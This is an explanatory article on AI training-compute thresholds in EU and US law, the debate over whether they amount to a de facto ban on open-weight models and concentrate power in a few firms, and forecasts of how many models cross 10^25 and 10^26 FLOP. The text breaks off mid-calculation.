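# Do compute thresholds for AI models amount to a ban on open release and concentrate power in a few companies?

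## Compute thresholds and open-weight models

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or an official guideline, above which an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the company that trained it becomes subject to certain duties. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models, California and New York have them in state law, and President Biden set one in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. Depending on the rule, a developer may have to notify an authority or test its model. Some proposals would have required developers to ask for permission first.

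Critics say that rules based on compute thresholds effectively ban releasing powerful models for anyone to download, and that they leave AI to a few companies. Supporters respond that the thresholds are high enough to cover only the largest models, and that publishing models above them remains legal. The dispute depends on what the thresholds count and what a developer gives away by publishing a model.

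### Weights, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a modest amount of code that uses them. During training, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model.

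One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

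Outsiders can estimate the total from two facts about a model. Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave the rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, derives the 6 by counting operations. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Correcting the weights afterwards requires two more calculations, one for the weights and one for the intermediate results inside the model. Each takes about as many operations as the reading did, so together they add four. The rule ignores some extra computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues found to be small for models of the usual proportions.

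Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the same figure, almost fifty times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 200,000 A100s running at that speed for a week.

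In a mixture-of-experts model, a popular design, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so the formula counts only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold. If all 400 billion parameters were active for every token, the estimate would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to its legal position. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) also counts only active parameters, as standard practice.

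There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to calculate the total. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend counting only pre-training, the long first run on general text. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, usually added about 1% in the cases they knew in 2024. The EU counts cumulative computation, which includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training text. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), for example, a developer that generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used for all 100.

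The Commission does not count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or generating artificial text that is already public. When a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the small model's total. Developers may use any method of estimation that they believe is accurate to within 30%, such as multiplying the number of chips by their speed, average utilisation and hours of use. This margin matters for models close to the threshold, but not for Llama 3.1 405B, whose total would still be about 2.7 × 10^25 if it were 30% lower.

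### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worried about models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks or help with weapons. Capability is hard to write into a statute because a developer can measure it only once the model exists, the tests go out of date quickly, and a company could tune a model to score below the cutoff on a particular test. The number of users is no better as an early warning, because nobody knows it until after release.

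Compute avoids most of these problems. Because a large training run ties up thousands of chips, a company plans it in detail and can estimate the total compute before training begins, then calculate it before release. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how much computation a customer used and can confirm the amount without seeing the customer's data or model design. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold also ends up with a weaker model.

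The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. As developers add compute, with data and parameters to match, a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way. Its abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, scores rose well above chance. Compute is linked to risk even less directly, because risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want regulators to use thresholds only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine, and to choose safeguards based on closer tests. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for such a filter, since it requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks.

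A high compute threshold spares universities and small companies, because the cost of training rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. These figures cover only the final training run, not salaries or experiments. The amount of computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold reaches poorer developers over time. But better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less and less compute, and so further below the threshold. According to estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, these improvements have been equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months.

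### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner such as a cloud company. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface and never hold its trained parameters, called weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private, as commercial developers commonly do.

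"Open source" means more than "open weight", but definitions vary. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

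The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not always require the training data itself. According to its notes, this is because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data, so the data does not play the role that source code plays in ordinary software. Even so, few well-known commercial models qualify. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice in organisations, list the research model OLMo among examples of open-source AI, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite among systems that fall short.

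The EU's test is less strict. Article 53(2) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, covers models released under a "free and open-source licence" that allows access, use, modification and distribution, provided the developer also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer need not publish the training code or a full account of the data, although a separate duty to publish a summary of the training content applies to open and closed models alike. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's test a "minimalist definition" and objects that meeting it does not enable anyone to reproduce a model.

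The Commission is stricter about the licence itself. Under its guidelines, a developer fails the test if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, charges for access, or requires companies with many users to obtain a further licence. The developer may require credit and insist that modified versions carry the same terms. It may also prohibit particular uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate, whereas the Open Source Initiative requires that use be allowed for "any purpose".

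Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, not an open-source one, in the terms used here. Meta described its publication as an "open release", but Meta's own licence requires the very largest companies to seek separate permission. inno3 cites Llama as a case of "open washing", or advertising a model as open while restricting its use. Even a less restrictive licence would not have qualified the model for the EU's lighter treatment, which mostly spares developers documentation, because systemic-risk models are excluded. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP belong to that class.

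### What publication makes irreversible

The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release. If users find a way to extract instructions for a weapon, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter, close accounts or shut the service down. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control over copies that others have downloaded.

Model weights can be copied like any other file. Once others have downloaded the weights and shared them elsewhere, the developer can delete its own page but cannot recall the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants to exploit a flaw in the original has reason to keep using it. The developer also cannot monitor use, because the model runs on other people's machines and their requests never reach the developer.

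Built-in safeguards are weaker for the same reason. Meta adds its safety measures to Llama in the later stage of training, and it published versions of the model from before and after that stage. It also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, but whoever downloads the main model decides whether to use it. Anyone with enough chips can also train the model further and change its behaviour. The Commission generally treats that person as the new responsible provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

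Permanence is also much of the appeal of open weights. If a hospital or laboratory builds on downloaded weights, no company can withdraw the model, change it without notice or read the requests sent to it.

In EU law, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the developer remains the provider even if another company runs the repository. The developer therefore has legal duties for a release it cannot undo. It can comply with a duty to file a report before publication, but may be unable to comply with a duty to correct or withdraw the model afterwards.

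### Thresholds in force, proposed and withdrawn

Most thresholds are set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The European threshold, 10^25, covered models that already existed in 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B. American lawmakers mostly chose 10^26, which no known model had passed when they began legislating. An early draft of a Chinese AI law made compute one of several criteria for "critical AI". In the US Senate, Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed a framework that would have tied a licence before deployment to a compute threshold.

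| Jurisdiction and rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Duty in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | In force since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU, Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Applied since August 2025 | Document the model and its training content |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish safety practices and report incidents |
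| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted | Publish safety practices and report incidents |
| United States, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in 2025 | Report training and test results to the government |
| United States, Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | Revoked in 2025 | Report training and test results to the government |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take safety precautions, including a means of shutdown |

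## The argument that thresholds ban open models and protect a few firms

None of the rules in the table forbids a developer to publish a model's weights. The critics' case is about effects, and at its strongest it has five premises:

1. Compute thresholds cover open-weight models, either already or soon.
2. A developer that publishes weights cannot carry out the duties that apply above the threshold.
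3. Compliance costs fall hardest on smaller developers.
4. Without strong open-weight models, a few firms control AI.
5. Those firms want this outcome and press for rules that bring it about.

The alleged ban arises if publishers of open-weight models cannot meet the legal requirements that apply above the threshold, because nobody could then lawfully publish a model of that size. The ban would concentrate power if open models are what keeps a few firms from controlling AI. Compliance costs could also concentrate power by driving out small developers, so thresholds could have that effect even if they do not ban open models.

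The claim about motives matters less to the critics' argument, because a company may want a good rule for selfish reasons, and sincere people may write a rule that unintentionally shuts out competitors. Critics use the claim mainly to explain why large AI companies ask for regulation and to persuade lawmakers to discount those companies' advice.

### The argument in 2023 and 2024

The argument took shape in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when leaders of AI companies began to warn publicly about human extinction. In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan answered in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a technology's greatest risks tend to come from the people who control it.

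In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, described what he saw as the motives behind AI regulation. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, quoted by Fudzilla (2023), he wrote that large companies would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors protected from new startup and open source competition". He compared the campaign for regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. As Fortune (2023) summarised his theory, Baptists wanted the ban because they believed that alcohol corrupted the country, and bootleggers wanted it because they sold illegal liquor. Andreessen thought that AI regulation also had both sincere supporters and supporters who stood to profit. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted to let large companies and startups build without government interference and let open-source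 AI spread freely, which would also suit an investor in startups.

A month later, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning school fast.ai, made the link to open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

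Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A developer that has to give this guarantee can come close only by keeping the model on its own servers and offering a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The developer could never give the same assurance for an open-weight model, even one trained in the same way on the same data, because anyone who downloads it can train it further for another purpose. Howard concludes that the white paper's safety guarantees are "incompatible with open source frontier models".

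He then argues that thresholds would concentrate power. People inside the company have the full model and can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build a better successor. Customers of the service can do these things only as far as the company allows, if at all. Each generation of models would widen the gap. Licensing would widen it further, since a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the leaders' models, and the board that granted permission would become an obvious target for lobbying.

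Howard estimated that training a model like GPT-4 cost about $100 million, which he thought most governments and thousands of large companies could afford. By that estimate, many organisations could own a powerful model, not only a few companies, although the rules he feared would stop them from sharing it with the public.

Howard's warning also depends on the forecast that AI will become the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he writes, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The white paper's case for controls also concerns AI that powerful, but Howard disagrees with it about whether society is safer when many people hold such a technology or when a few do.

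Howard supported rules on high-risk uses of AI and was open to requiring developers to disclose how they built and trained a model, which he compared to nutrition labels on food. His reasoning about guarantees and licences therefore gives no reason to call a reporting requirement a ban.

That autumn, two prominent researchers took up the argument. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In 2024 Ben Brooks, who had led public policy at Stability AI, a publisher of open image models, defended open release in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine.

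### The argument in 2026

In 2023 Howard ranked the best open models alongside the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), even sceptics rated it close to the best public models of early 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions.

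The AI industry responded with an open letter, dated 24 July, defending open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories. Anthropic declined to sign. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned*, its chief executive wrote that the company was not asking for a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wanted safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

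Several critics argued that this amounted to a ban. The writer Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, added in his headline that the company just wanted to ban everything that made open-weight models good. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argued that asking for what amounts to a ban is asking for a ban, which is true but leaves open whether mandatory testing amounts to one. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* made the more cautious claim that such measures could "significantly restrict" open models.

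Much of this dispute was about sanctions, export controls and capability tests, which are different policies from a compute threshold. Stout, for example, argues that a ban on open-weight models would give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". A duty to publish safety practices that applies above 10^26 FLOP would not do that by itself.

The strongest version of this argument about threshold rules in 2026 came in September from the newsletter Amuse on X, because its author read a bill and described how it could exclude competitors without forbidding anything. The bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. The very largest would also have to hire independent assessors licensed by the Department of Commerce.

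The author imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. The author argues that the shortage of inspectors has the same effect as a ban. In AI, a firm with $5 billion in revenue could keep a scarce assessor on retainer and wait, while a laboratory with twelve engineers might run out of money before it got an assessment.

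The same article contains the main reply. The duty to hire licensed assessors would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the laboratory with twelve engineers would never have to wait for one. The author mainly worries that access to an assessor could become a condition of competing. The argument also applies equally to closed and open models, and the bill's top tier depends on money rather than compute.

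In August, Mark Zuckerberg argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralisation. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business.

The comparison works where defence keeps pace with attack. Amodei doubts that this holds in biology, where he fears capable models could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences take years to build. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle an engineered pandemic. The wide access Zuckerberg proposes would also run largely through Meta's own service, with free tiers and an auction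 for computing capacity, which people could use without having a model's weights.

### The case for thresholds

Supporters of thresholds dispute these criticisms, pointing first to how few developers the rules reach. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue line. He overstated the exemption, since a smaller developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP still has to report serious incidents, but the law does place most of the burden on large companies.

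Supporters also distinguish reporting from prohibition. A developer that must publish its safety practices or send test results to an authority can still publish the weights afterwards. On this view, a rule is a ban only if it lets someone refuse permission to release a model or requires continuing control over it. Most thresholds in force trigger neither kind of rule, although the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks may be an exception.

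Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety research, replied in 2023 that the cost of compute had already excluded small firms. If a startup could never afford a training run above the threshold, a rule that applies only above it does not restrict the startup.

This addresses the complaint about who can train such models, but not the complaint about who can use them. A university or startup that cannot spend $70 million on a training run can download and adapt a model that someone else spent that much to train. If a rule stopped the few companies that can afford large runs from publishing their weights, small firms would lose access to those models despite having no duties under the rule.

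Amodei responds that open weights disperse power less than their defenders claim. He thinks AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because stronger models need more compute. Running a large downloaded model also takes many chips, so publishing the weights shifts some power towards whoever owns the most chips, and those are mostly the same leading companies.

He also denies that the only choice is between regulation that favours a few companies and wide distribution. He argues that fair institutions can spread power, and compares them to courts, which may feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He says the right rules would leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

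How much room thresholds would leave for open release depends on the test. An open-weight model could score the same as a closed one when tested as released, but still fail if examiners also considered what other people might do to it after download. According to *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Amodei has called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent testing. That power could become a ban on open release if the testing standard assumed that the developer keeps control of the model.

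Supporters and critics are closer on the question of motives than they sound. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", even though cheaper open models threaten their business (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Not all advocates of strict controls want to restrict open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open models, argues that governments should stop the development of more advanced AI and can do so without banning open models.

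### What counts as a de facto ban

A de facto ban is a rule that permits open release but sets a condition that no one publishing weights can meet at a bearable cost. A cost is bearable if a developer willing to pay for the training run and wanting to publish the model would still publish it at that cost.

A rule that adds ordinary costs or delays still lets a developer publish its model. A rule that sets a condition, such as running a test, becomes a ban only if no developer that releases its weights openly can meet it. If Meta could meet the condition but a non-profit laboratory could not, the rule would not be a ban, but it would still support the charge that rules concentrate power.

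A rule requiring developers to file test results and wait 30 days before publishing would delay open release without banning it, since developers could still publish. A month does matter in a fast-moving field. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If only open models had to wait, that gap would grow to about five months. If closed models had to wait as well, it would stay the same. Platformer reads Zuckerberg as treating even a month's delay to American releases as a danger, because China might pull ahead. That may be a good reason to oppose the rule.

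A longer wait could amount to a ban. If a developer had to wait nine months for an assessor, more than twice the gap that Mozilla estimated, few people would want the model by the time it came out. If an official could extend the wait without limit, the official could in effect block the release.

If paperwork cost 1% of the training run, it would come to about $70,000 for a model at 10^25 FLOP and $700,000 for one at 10^26, based on Heim and Koessler's estimates. A developer that has already spent $70 million on computation is unlikely to abandon publication over another $700,000, so the paperwork would be a cost rather than a ban. If it cost $700,000 whatever the size of the model, it would add 10% to the $7 million run. That would be a much heavier burden on the smaller developer, but it would apply to closed and open models alike.

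A duty to guarantee that no altered copy of a model will ever cause harm would be a de facto ban on open release, even if the law never mentioned weights. Publishers of weights could not meet it however much they spent, because they have no control over downloaded copies and one harmful use would break the guarantee. A company with a closed model could not promise perfect safety either, but it could withdraw an altered version that caused trouble.

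A small change in the rule's wording would let the developer comply before anyone else had a copy of the model. The rule could require it to test how easily others could remove the model's safeguards and to publish the results.

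## Which models and developers the thresholds catch

Europe's compute threshold for the heaviest duties, 10^25 FLOP, already covers some open-weight models. Critics of the American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, rely mainly on forecasts. Most companies do not publish their training compute, so the counts of models above both thresholds are based on outside estimates. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

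Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. Epoch believes another 22 models fall below 10^25 but cannot rule out that they exceed it. It puts only two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus figure is speculative, and Epoch's notes give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below the American threshold of 10^26.

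The totals must be higher by now, since developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

### Open-weight models above 10^25

Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were closed models when they came out. Further down Epoch's list, developers have published the weights of at least four models:

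| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | High precision |

The terms of release vary. Mistral offers Large 2 for research and sells licences for commercial use, and xAI published Grok-2's weights about a year after it launched the model.

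Epoch's best estimates come from disclosed facts, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Where a company discloses neither, Epoch estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch estimated Mistral Large 2 partly in this way, and if that estimate is too high by the average factor, the true figure is about 9.5 × 10^24. For eight closed models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure and infers from the company's resources that the model exceeds 10^25.

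Chinese companies matter here because most of the leading ones publish their weights. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on China and technology, reported in October that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure from Epoch, and that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed 10^26. The Epoch figure is approximate, since Epoch's older list puts one Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25 based on its test scores. By either estimate, the largest Chinese runs are above the European threshold and well below the American one.

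In Europe, a model's legal position depends on more than its compute. The AI Act applies only to models on the EU market, and models that were there before August 2025 have a transitional period. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic, the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures in late August 2026 and by October was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, some Chinese. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. These companies far outnumber the 12 developers on Epoch's list, but some may not have a model above the threshold.

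### Why a fixed line catches more models each year

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30. The leading companies stay above a threshold once they cross it, so each new generation of their models adds to the count. Other developers cross it later as computation gets cheaper. The run that Heim and Koessler estimated at $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026 if prices kept falling at their past rate.

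Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds. They estimated how much computation the world will use to train AI, then calculated how many models of each size that would produce.

They started with the total computation used for AI. Historical data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip production and investment suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a central estimate of 4.1 times. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research.

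Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and earlier years were similar. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. A small share for the largest model leaves room for many others of similar size. Their simulation drew models at random from each size class until it had used up that class's compute. They ran it 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes as well as a central one.

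| Models at the end of each year, central forecast (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

On the central forecast, 22 models cross the European threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The count grows by more each year, although the percentage growth slows.

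Kumar and Manning tested the method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range. This is a weak test, because they had used data from those same years to build the method. The 2024 result is more informative, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its estimated value. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch had counted 24. Epoch's count of 33 in mid-2025 is also roughly consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year. The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check, because outsiders know least about the largest closed models.

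Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance and the length of the run, then assumed that other models would trail the largest one much as they had in the past. Its central projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 if investment stalls and about 80 if it booms. For 2030, the central projection was 235 models, with 61 in the low scenario and 528 in the high one. The central scenario assumes that one company will own a cluster of chips worth $200 billion by then.

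The two forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30, are close, but both draw on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Both also leave out smaller models that never became well known. Epoch counts a model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, are a single entry. A regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to supervise. The number could also be lower than forecast, because Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never reach the European market and that the rules may discourage companies from releasing others.

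Neither study forecasts open-weight models separately. If their share stayed at four in 33, as on Epoch's list, about nine of 77 models would be open-weight. That is a rough guess, but even a handful would make the critics' first premise true at the 10^25 threshold.

### Raising the line or letting it move

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, which lets it update parts of the AI Act without a new vote on the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).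 But by April it had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The Act's compute threshold still appears to be 10^25. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and added new prohibitions (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

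Under Kumar and Manning's central forecast, raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. All four open-weight models in the table above would fall below it, as would the largest Chinese runs. But the count would start rising immediately and pass today's count by 2028.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest model. A regulator could, for example, identify the largest existing model every three months and apply the rules to any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. Their central forecast is that this rule would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. A threshold at a third of the largest model's compute would catch about six to eight a year.

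Grok 4 is the largest known training run, so a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would now be about 5 × 10^25, and every open-weight model in the table would fall below it. A moving threshold would therefore answer most of the critics' first premise for models so far, and supervisors could plan for a steady workload.

If the threshold moved as companies trained larger models, a developer planning a run could not be sure where it would be by the time the run finished, because that would depend on competitors' runs, which are often secret. A moving threshold would also release older and smaller models from scrutiny whether or not they had become safer. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after another company trains one 50 times larger. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether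 risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the largest model. A moving threshold makes more sense if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has yet had time to study.

### The lower European line and modified models

The EU sets a much lower threshold for ordinary general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as one if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs about $70,000. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above this threshold, ten times as many as above 10^25. The lower threshold therefore covers most serious open-weight developers, including some universities. But crossing it triggers only the lighter duties, and models that qualify as open source under the EU's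 definition are exempt from much of the documentation.

People who adapt someone else's model become its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, which is exceptional according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They often won't know the original figure, in which case they should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. For a systemic-risk model this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $2.3 million of computation at Heim and Koessler's prices. For other general-purpose models it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $23,000.

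Someone who modifies an ordinary model heavily enough to cross that point has to document only the modification, including its added data. Someone who does the same to a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The rule lets developers use more compute to modify a large model than a small one before they count as providers, because the limit rises with the compute used to train the original. A developer could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Nemotron-4 340B and remain a user, but would become a provider by using 5 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^23 FLOP.

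### How capable models stay below a line

A count of the models above a threshold leaves out the strong models below it. ChinaTalk's October report implies that the estimated training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is below the American threshold of 10^26, so an open model can come near the leading closed ones without crossing it.

One reason is the mixture-of-experts design. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters, and one of them, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has its dimensions in its name: 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. Counting only the active ones, the number of training tokens that would take the model to 10^26 FLOP is:

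10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

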